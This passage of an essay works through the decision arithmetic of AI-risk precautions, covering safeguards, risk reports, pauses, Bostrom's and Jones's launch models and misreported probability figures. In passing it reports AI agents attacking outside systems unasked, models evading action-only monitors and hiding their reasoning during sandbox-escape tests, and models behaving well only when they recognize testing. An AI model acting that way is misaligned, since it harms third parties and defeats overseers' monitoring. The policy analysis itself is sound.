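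In an invented example, a model that is over the line and has no special safeguards has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of being used in an attack that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, or $1 billion at $10 million per life. Safeguards that would prevent half of this loss and cost $50 million a year break even if there is a 10% chance that the model is over the line. An engineer who puts that chance at 15% and one who puts it at 90% should both support the safeguards.

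Now suppose the only precaution is to withhold the model, which prevents the whole loss but costs $600 million a year in lost business and benefits to users. Withholding breaks even when the probability of the harm is 60%, and the two engineers no longer agree. Being unable to rule out a danger is a reasonable ground for using filters, but a weak one for withholding a product unless the harm is much larger than in this example.

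Even for the filters, "cannot rule out" is too vague to settle the decision. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is over the threshold can't rule it out either, but at these prices they should not pay for the safeguards. The companies' decisions make sense if their staff thought the chance was much higher than 2%, as the test results suggest.

The burden of the precaution may also explain why companies keep to thresholds more easily when the safeguards are ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. An inconclusive test could then have stopped the company's main business if the safeguards for that level were not ready.

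Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has main chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and covers the AI Safety Levels only in an appendix. Unlike the thresholds, the risk reports address how much risk the company's models pose given existing safeguards.

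### What "very low" means

Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In the report for Claude Opus 4.6, it concluded that the risk from sabotage by the model itself was "very low but not negligible". This takes the Claude Opus 4 approach one step further, because Anthropic acts as though the model might be above the threshold and argues that the risk is small anyway, instead of trying to show that the model is below it.

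That argument needs an upper bound on risk, which is harder to support than one on ability. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report made a related claim, that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development in any field was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this claim with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. The risk could still have been very low, but this finding means the report did not give readers who began with a higher estimate enough reason to abandon it.

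Anthropic's second report, published in August 2026, raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (the danger that a model with the wrong goals does serious harm) from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", though with less conviction, because the models now do so well on the best tests that the tests can't measure further progress. METR had described the February rating for the same risk as "very low", so the two outside readers differ on whether the rating changed.

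The ratings are words, so anyone who wants to compare them with a break-even level has to supply a number. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people. "Very low" could reasonably mean 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected loss 1,000 lives, or $10 billion. It could also reasonably mean one in a million, which makes the expected loss one life, or $10 million. An extra safeguard that costs $1 billion and removes half of the risk would be worth far more than its price in the first case and far less in the second. A move from "very low" to "low" shows that the company's estimate of the risk has risen, but not whether it has doubled or increased a hundredfold.

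The most serious problem in the August report was Anthropic's discovery that the classifiers it introduced with Claude Opus 4, which were supposed to run on its models' conversations, had not been running on chats with its contractors. Putting a number on the risk would not have prevented this. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, covered 133 million chats. On those chats r, the share of risk removed by the classifiers, was zero. Contractors are presumably less likely than the general public to include a terrorist, so the added risk may have been small. But when Anthropic published its February report, the classifiers were off and nobody there had noticed. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic later retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons.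 The formula in *Probing the Improbable* allows for this kind of mistake, where the risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety argument is wrong.

### The European Union's safety margin

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, have to state in advance how they will decide whether a severe risk is acceptable. They define measurable levels of risk, at least partly in terms of what a model can do, and explain why some levels are acceptable. They also have to leave a safety margin below the limit, which should allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, improvements made after the tests, and safeguards that people get around. If the risk is not acceptable with that margin included, the company has to reduce it before going ahead.

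A model's test score is a lower bound on its ability, and adding the margin gives a rough upper bound. Suppose a company decides that a model scoring 60% on a test of laboratory skills is too dangerous without special safeguards. The company also knows that better prompting has sometimes raised earlier models' scores by 15 points after release. Only a model that scores below 45% is then clearly under the limit. A model that scores 50% is inside the margin, so the company has to treat it as though it might be over the limit.

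The Code does not set a common limit or margin. A company that chose a margin of 5 points instead of 15 could release the same model without the extra safeguards, and the regulator would have to decide whether 5 points was appropriate. Established fields of engineering have more guidance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that organizations normally choose their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they measure anything. They found that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus and that its safety practices often depart from established risk management. The Code requires companies to set their criteria before they measure, but it leaves the acceptable level of risk largely up to them.

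### An upper bound can expire

A safety margin allows for some change after the tests, but the evidence behind a ceiling can also weaken. Companies increasingly rely on monitoring, in which one AI model reviews another's actions, and often its written reasoning, to catch dangerous behavior before it does harm. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its monitoring and its models' limited ability to reason "opaquely", without writing the reasoning down.

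In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that several of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening. Its report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), draws on tests of models before their release. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning text shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

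Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model attempts something catastrophic during a year, and monitors would stop 99% of such attempts. The risk of a catastrophe that year is then 1 in 10,000. If the next model is no more likely to make an attempt, but reasons less visibly and monitors would stop only 90% of its attempts, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000. A company that kept using the old upper bound would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

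Once testers have shown that a model can do something, its successors can usually do it too, so a floor on ability usually carries over to new models. A ceiling on ability or risk needs new evidence for each model, and that evidence is getting harder to collect. Models have outgrown some tests, and a model may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Rapid development also shortens the time a ceiling remains useful. METR estimated in the fall of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

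### Amodei's case for slowing down

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should slow down, for two main reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet. He wrote that if slowing down gave companies "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and they used the time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

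At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no particular incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants legislation that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

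Amodei's case for these measures doesn't depend on his 25% estimate of the chance that things go very badly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small.

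He is right that there is no single fixed probability, but the break-even formula doesn't assume one, because r already stands for how much a choice lowers the risk. The claim that the risk depends on our choices means that r can be large for some set of choices, but it doesn't establish how large r is for a six-week delay.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated the effects on timing with a model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

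| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
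| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

The waiting periods have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The six-week delay has even less effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly low. Still, Gould and Bostock point out that none of these figures is close to the extra year or two in Amodei's September essay. Amodei's claim that an extra year would greatly reduce the risk therefore supports what Anthropic is doing only indirectly.

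### The minimum effect the argument needs

A small effect may be enough, though, if the cost is small too. Suppose the six-week delay costs $10 billion, including lost business and the benefits that people receive later than they otherwise would. If the loss is $3.4 quadrillion, as in the $30 billion policy, the delay breaks even when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about three in a million. For someone who puts p at 5%, that is about 1/17,000 of the risk.

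If an extra year would remove a fifth of the risk, and each day contributes equally, a delay of 2.5 days, the midpoint of 2 to 3, would remove about 1/730 of the risk. At a p of 5%, that reduction is worth around $230 billion, far more than the cost. At 1%, it is worth about $47 billion. At 0.12%, the skeptics' figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, it is worth $5.6 billion, and the delay is not justified.

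So Amodei can defend the delay to most people who think the risk is serious, without having to say exactly how large it is. The weak point of this defense is its assumption that every day of delay helps equally. Three more days will do almost nothing if making advanced AI safe requires a discovery that is ten years away, and they will do little if another company builds the dangerous system first.

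However, the estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's stated purpose was to have better security and alignment in place before it started training. If six weeks of work made the next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. Evaluating the policy would require an estimate of that benefit, which the forecast of arrival dates can't provide.

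The pause might also have almost no downside and almost no benefit. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that if the company was using the announcement as cover to keep racing, someone inside would probably expose it.

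### Slower compared with what?

A delay can be better than no delay and still be too short. If two and a half days are worth $230 billion, then under the same assumptions a full year is worth $34 trillion, more than the annual GDP of the United States. Anyone who defends the six-week delay in this way has to explain why Anthropic should not stop for much longer.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues this point in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, and that all progress halts during each 14-day wait, which adds up to 84 days. He writes that he would normally be grateful for three more months of life, but that Anthropic could also abandon the project. He compares Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick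 fog and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85, when the driver should stop the car. In his view, anyone on track to destroy the world has a duty to delay or avoid it unconditionally, whatever their competitors do.

Häggström's conclusion follows if an AI company can stop the way a driver can park a car. Amodei denies that Anthropic has that option. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that's right, others would catch up after Anthropic had delayed for a few months, and waiting longer would remove little further risk.

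This explains why one company might choose a short delay over a long one, but it doesn't show that continuing is safe enough. For that, Amodei relies on an upper bound, his belief that the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

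Amodei also writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This is the opposite of the default the company used for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it added safeguards because it could not show that they were unnecessary. It would take the much more expensive precaution of stopping only if it were convinced that safe development is impossible, so being unable to rule out catastrophe would not be enough.

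## When the same reasoning supports the opposite policy

Amodei refuses to stop building AI partly because he expects others to carry on without Anthropic. If they are also less careful, a pause by Anthropic could raise the risk of catastrophe. The argument that it should pause "even if the risk is only 1%" would then fail, and a risk of 10% would make the case against pausing stronger.

Such arguments assume that caution becomes more valuable as p, the probability of catastrophe, rises. This is false if r, the share of risk removed, falls fast enough as p rises, as it could for the town below the cracking dam. For policies that would slow or stop AI development, r may even be negative, meaning that the policies would increase the risk.

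### How more danger can make caution worse

Suppose a careful company is about to build an AI system that has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its government could ban the project. There is a 50% chance that the ban would stop everyone. Otherwise, a careless developer abroad would build the system, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. The risk with the ban is half of 10%, or 5%, so the ban would raise the risk by one percentage point.

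If the technology is twice as dangerous in anyone's hands, the ban raises the risk from 8% to 10%. No lower bound on p can justify the ban, because r is −25%. Its supporters would instead need evidence that it has more than a 60% chance of stopping everyone.

A policy can also create new dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped start the public debate about AI and extinction, lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire. For example, an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. Enforcing a pause might require a control apparatus that moves the world toward totalitarianism. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances in a sudden and riskier jump when the pause ends.

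Suppose a ban removes 10% of the AI risk, p, but adds a 0.2% chance of an equally deadly war over its enforcement. If the chance of war stays at 0.2%, the ban lowers the total risk whenever p is above 2%. But governments that think AI is more dangerous may be more willing to fight over it. If p is 8% and the chance of war is 1%, the ban removes 0.8 percentage points of risk and adds 1, so it raises the total even though p is above 2%.

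Forgone benefits usually just raise the cost, C, and therefore the break-even probability. But the benefits and the risk tend to go together. Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI seems most likely to threaten extinction in the same circumstances in which it could raise living standards enormously.

Suppose two people care only about years of life, and both think the average person has 40 years left. One expects AI to be a modest tool, with a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise a gain of 0.2 years of life. The expected loss is 0.4 years and the expected gain is about 0.2, so this person should favor a ban. The other expects superintelligence, with a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise a gain of 20 years. The expected loss is 4 years and the expected gain is 18, so this person should oppose the ban despite seeing ten times the risk.

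### A floor on the net effect

A supporter of caution therefore needs a floor on how much the policy lowers the risk overall. Let q be the probability of catastrophe with the policy in place, including any danger the policy creates. The policy is worth its cost if

(p − q) × L > C,

where C now includes the benefits that people give up. A bounding argument needs a floor on p − q that is higher than C/L, and so higher than zero. A floor on p is not enough, because a large p is compatible with an even larger q.

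The $30 billion policy costs $300 billion over its ten years, so p − q has to be at least 0.0088 percentage points. Research, testing and inspections probably lower the risk at least a little, although some safety research also helps companies build more powerful systems sooner. It is less clear whether a pause would lower the risk on balance, and the answer depends on who pauses.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for extra precautions, because the pause would end when a competitor caught up. But leads are now only a few months long. A national moratorium could last longer, but with a greater risk of handing the technology to the military or to other countries. An international ban with good verification would leave fewer places for the work to move to, but Bostrom worries that it would become permanent. People who want a treaty can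 reasonably reply that they want one, rather than a pause by one company, because the work would otherwise move elsewhere, but they still have to show that countries would comply.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom's main argument concerns the benefits of building superintelligence. He compares building it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas opponents sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient might live several more months. The surgery could kill them immediately, but if it succeeds, they gain many years. He argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure aging and disease.

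He counts only people who are alive today, and his simplest model counts only how long they live. They have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. The only options are to launch it now or never. If x is the chance that it goes badly, launching increases life expectancy when

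(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

This is a bounding argument for launching. Irving estimates the risk at 50% and LeCun is not worried at all, but on these assumptions both should prefer launching now to never launching. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%, still far above most published estimates.

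The arithmetic is right, but it treats a small chance of a very long life as equivalent to a certain life of ordinary length. At a 97% risk, a person has a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, which averages out to 42 years. Bostrom himself writes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately.

### What changes if people can wait

His later models add the option of launching later. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile until another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than the delay costs. In symbols, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

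(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k),

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table gives the result for three speeds of research:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is now 5% | Wait if it is now 20% | Wait if it is now 50% | Wait if it is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
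| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects it to fall by 10% a year should wait more than nine years, even though 50% is well below 97.1%. The 97.1% figure is only for comparing launching now with never launching, not with launching in 2036.

Under the model, people who are pessimistic about safety research also have a reason to hurry. If the risk is 50% and research lowers it by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting would add very little safety while people continued to die.

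Other assumptions matter just as much. If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, the break-even risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises to about 72%. Giving less weight to each additional year of a very long life favors longer waits before launch.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. In one of his scenarios, they would reach that point in five years by default. With an initial risk of 20%, the best plan would be to get there immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launching. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On these assumptions, someone who wants a pause before launch should oppose slowing development now.

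### Objections and Bostrom's reply

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader worked out that, in the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. The reader thought most people would find the second option horrible, and that the first is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because it may leave no survivors.

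Bostrom replied that he had not offered 97% as an acceptable risk. Under its assumptions, the simple model shows only that launching increases life expectancy at risks up to that level, and it leaves out important considerations such as how the gains and losses are distributed. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the expected results were the same.

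The reply is fair, and the paper includes a warning that the analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the later models also support launching at high risk. In the table above, a person who expects the risk to fall by 10% a year should launch when there is still a 19% chance that everyone dies.

Other readers objected to counting only the well-being of people alive today. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality. Another pointed out that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he regards counting only existing people as just a possible part of a more complete view. In response to the point about children, he added that people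 also want their parents to live.

Häggström's main concern in *Full speed ahead!* is consent. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also criticizes Bostrom for publishing the calculation for existing people first and leaving the one for future people until later.

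Leaving out future people has a large effect on the result. Suppose that 10^16 people would live in the future if superintelligence were never built, each for 70 years, and that superintelligence would not make their lives longer or better. The break-even risk then falls from 97% to about one in 60,000. The omission was a cautious simplification for safety spending, but here it may make launching look much better than it is.

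The model also leaves out what medicine could do without superintelligence. If ordinary research would let people live another 700 years, the break-even risk in the simple model would be 50% instead of 97%. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-aging treatments could justify much longer delays, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

### Jones on growth and longer lives

In Jones's first model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best choice is never to turn the AI on.

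Most people would probably value a second doubling of their income less than the first. Jones represents this with a parameter, γ. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only about one sixth better than it is for an average American today, so the most people could gain from growth is small compared with what they would lose by dying.

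In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people start using the AI. The highest risk worth taking depends on γ and on what the AI provides:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as extinction risk. An extra year of life directly offsets the loss of a year, whereas a person gains less from each extra dollar as they get richer. Halving the death rate in his model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With no discounting, that would be worth an extinction risk of up to 50%, since a 50% chance of 200 years averages 100 years. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, which lowers this to 25%, and faster growth accounts for the rest of the figures in the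 last column.

The median AI researcher's 5% is above the acceptable risk if γ is 2 or 3 and AI brings only 10% growth. If AI would also double people's life expectancy, the acceptable risk is far above 5%. Two people can agree about p and the value of money and still disagree about launching because only one expects AI to cure cancer and heart disease.

Discounting the future less can also raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk to 3.1% if γ is 2 and lifespans don't increase, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If the death rate also halves, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because future generations would benefit from longer lives too.

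Jones notes that his models equate the certain death of a tenth of the population with a 10% chance of extinction, though many people would consider extinction worse. Counting extinction as worse would lower all of these figures. He also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first, which could justify a delay.

*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds some of what Jones left out. If the economy also grows by 2% a year without AI, people have less reason to take the risk. Houlden then tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases, the pause makes people slightly worse off because it delays the growth from AI. It helps only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the pause cuts the risk to 0.9% or people discount the future at a low rate.

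### Pascal's mugging

Counting future people can make the loss, L, so large that the break-even probability is close to zero. Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. This follows if extinction would prevent at least 10^16 future lives, because lowering the risk by 10^-8 would then save at least 100 million lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, the policy that costs $30 billion a year, or $300 billion over ten years, would be worth the money if it lowered the risk by just over three in a trillion.

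Almost any policy could pass such a test. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about the prospect of politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally as a guide to policy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the general problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always promise more. If Pascal simply multiplies probabilities by payoffs, some promise will be large enough to persuade him. For example, if he thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, a promise of a quadrillion happy days is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation, so he hands over the wallet.

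The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. A traditional reply is that one of many possible gods might reward doubters and punish believers. Similarly, the mugger might be testing people and plan to punish anyone greedy enough to pay. If the chance of this is also about one in a trillion, Pascal has no more reason to pay than to refuse.

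The "many gods" reply shows that Pascal has no evidence about which of the two chances is larger, so he can't tell whether paying helps or hurts. It doesn't show that the chances cancel exactly, and when the stakes are large enough, even a slight difference between them would decide the matter.

The same is true of an AI policy supported only by a one-in-a-billion chance that it prevents extinction. An opponent can imagine a one-in-a-billion chance that the policy causes extinction, perhaps by preventing the development of an AI system that would have stopped a pandemic. Then p − q would have no lower bound above zero.

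### The one percent doctrine

American officials once applied a similar rule to a 1% probability. According to Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Vice President Dick Cheney stated the rule in November 2001, after hearing that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. He said that if there was a 1% chance of this, the government had to treat it as a certainty in deciding how to respond.

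A 1% chance of a nuclear attack justifies a large effort to prevent one, but treating that chance as a certainty overstates the expected benefit of prevention by a factor of 100. In the flood example, evacuation would prevent $400 million of damage if the flood came. At a 1% chance, the town should pay up to $4 million to evacuate, but a council that followed Cheney would pay up to $400 million.

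The rule also contradicts itself when the response is dangerous. If there is a 1% chance that a country will give terrorists a nuclear weapon and a 1% chance that invading it will lead to an equally terrible attack, officials would have to treat both as certain. With a bounding argument, they would leave the 1% at 1%, subtract any risk that the response would add, and compare the result with the break-even level.

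### Should people ignore tiny probabilities?

One way to escape the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a cutoff of about one in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day. He reasoned that men of that age did not worry about this risk, so nobody needs to worry about anything less likely. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended ignoring tiny probabilities and put his own cutoff at about one in two quadrillion.

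The two cutoffs differ by a factor of 200 billion, and neither is obviously better. Small risks can also add up. If 10,000 companies each take an independent one-in-20,000 risk of causing a catastrophe, all of them can ignore it under Buffon's rule, but together they create a 39% chance of at least one. Whether a risk is small enough to ignore also depends on how people describe it, since they can divide any danger into routes so specific that each falls below the cutoff.

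Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a deeper difficulty in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. That seems like a good trade, and so does each later one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the chance of success by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with about a 2 in 10^22 chance of working, and will almost certainly die that night.

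Anyone who refuses to end up with the last ticket must either reject one of the trades, even though it offers a vastly longer life for a tiny increase in risk, or deny that the last ticket is better than the first while accepting that each is better than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas find all of these options hard to accept. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that letting tiny chances of enormous gains determine the choice may be the least bad option.

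Governments can act on a floor of 1% or 10% without settling this dispute. Both floors are far above Buffon's cutoff and matter even without enormous stakes. If L counts only living Americans, it is $3.4 quadrillion, so eliminating a 1% risk is worth $34 trillion and eliminating a one-in-a-billion risk is worth $3.4 million. A supporter of the $30 billion policy who can defend only the one-in-a-billion floor would need an L about 88,000 times larger to justify the ten-year cost of $300 billion. The obvious way to get one is to count a vast number of future people, which repeats the mugger's arithmetic.

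Even if p is at least 1%, a policy's effect can be small. If the policy removes 1% of a 1% risk, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000, which is Buffon's cutoff. But people often pay for safety improvements of that size, for example when they buy a safer car.

A small probability can still be a reason to act. Astronomers can justify looking for asteroids even if the yearly chance of a catastrophic impact is one in a million, because they have evidence about how often impacts happen and know that finding an asteroid early makes it easier to deflect. A one-in-a-billion floor on AI risk has no comparable evidence. For a floor of 1%, supporters can point to evidence for particular steps in their argument, such as AI systems that have pursued goals nobody intended. An opponent who thinks a pause would be more dangerous than continuing then needs evidence too, for example that developers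 in other countries would ignore the pause and take fewer precautions.

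## How bounds come to be read as estimates

A floor of 1% or 10% can settle a decision only if the people deciding know that it is a floor. They usually hear it from a journalist, a campaigner or a politician, often without the words "at least" or "more than". The number then looks like someone's best guess, and people use it in ways that a floor doesn't justify.

### Hubinger's "more than 10%"

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed in a post that gave a lower bound on the risk but no best guess: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about later systems that improve themselves.

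CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the bound in its headline. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* did too, but the line underneath described this as "just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds", a joke about a New York football team. The joke works only if 10% is the estimate, because a probability above 10% could be far higher than the Jets' chances.

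Maxwell (2026) quoted Hubinger's post in full in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, an article for the San Francisco news site SFist, but dropped "more than" from the headline and the opening sentence. Maxwell also wrote in the opening sentence that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger had not stated. The added condition weakens his claim. For example, if he saw an even chance that people would adopt safeguards that remove the risk, an overall risk above 10% would mean a risk above 20% without safeguards.

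Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, changed more when he wrote that "Anthropic's lead AI safety researcher just resigned" and had put the chance of human extinction at 10% (Khanna, 2026). This merges Coxon, who resigned but had worked on pretraining, with Hubinger, who held the senior safety job and gave the number. Solender (2026) kept them separate a day later in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. The merged researcher is more persuasive than either real one because he runs safety, gives a number and quits over it. Khanna also left out the decade, so his readers couldn't tell what period the 10% covered.

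Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition with more than 29,000 signatures, credits the figure to insiders in general and warns that AI could kill everyone "by 2030", which is close to Coxon's date. A reader who combines the two gets a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which neither man claimed. Spread evenly, 10% by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, compared with about 1% a year for 10% over ten years.

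The missing "more than" may not matter for Khanna's purposes. He wanted measures including a federal agency for AI, certification before release and mandatory insurance. If those measures break even below 10%, both "10%" and "more than 10%" support them. The omission matters when the break-even level is higher, or when people are choosing between two precautions. Suppose an engineer tells the town by the river that the chance of a flood is "more than 10%" and privately thinks it is 30%. If the council hears 10%, it will choose the evacuation, with an expected net benefit of $39 million, over the emergency barrier, with $29.5 million. At 30%, the barrier's expected net benefit is $9.5 million higher than the evacuation's.

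### Why a percentage sounds like a measurement

Jake Gold, a software engineer, quotes Hubinger's bound correctly but objects to it in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He argues that journalists and others without technical training will hear "10%" from the head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he points out that there are no past cases to base such an estimate on. He wants people at AI companies to explain the dangers without attaching a probability.

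Gold is probably right about how the number sounds. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of research on how people understand forecasts, finds that numbers suggest measurement and calculation, and make a speaker seem more expert. The review also describes the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten's principle that an estimate should be only as precise as its subject allows. By that standard "more than 10%" is better than "10%", so the people who dropped "more than" made the problem Gold raised worse.

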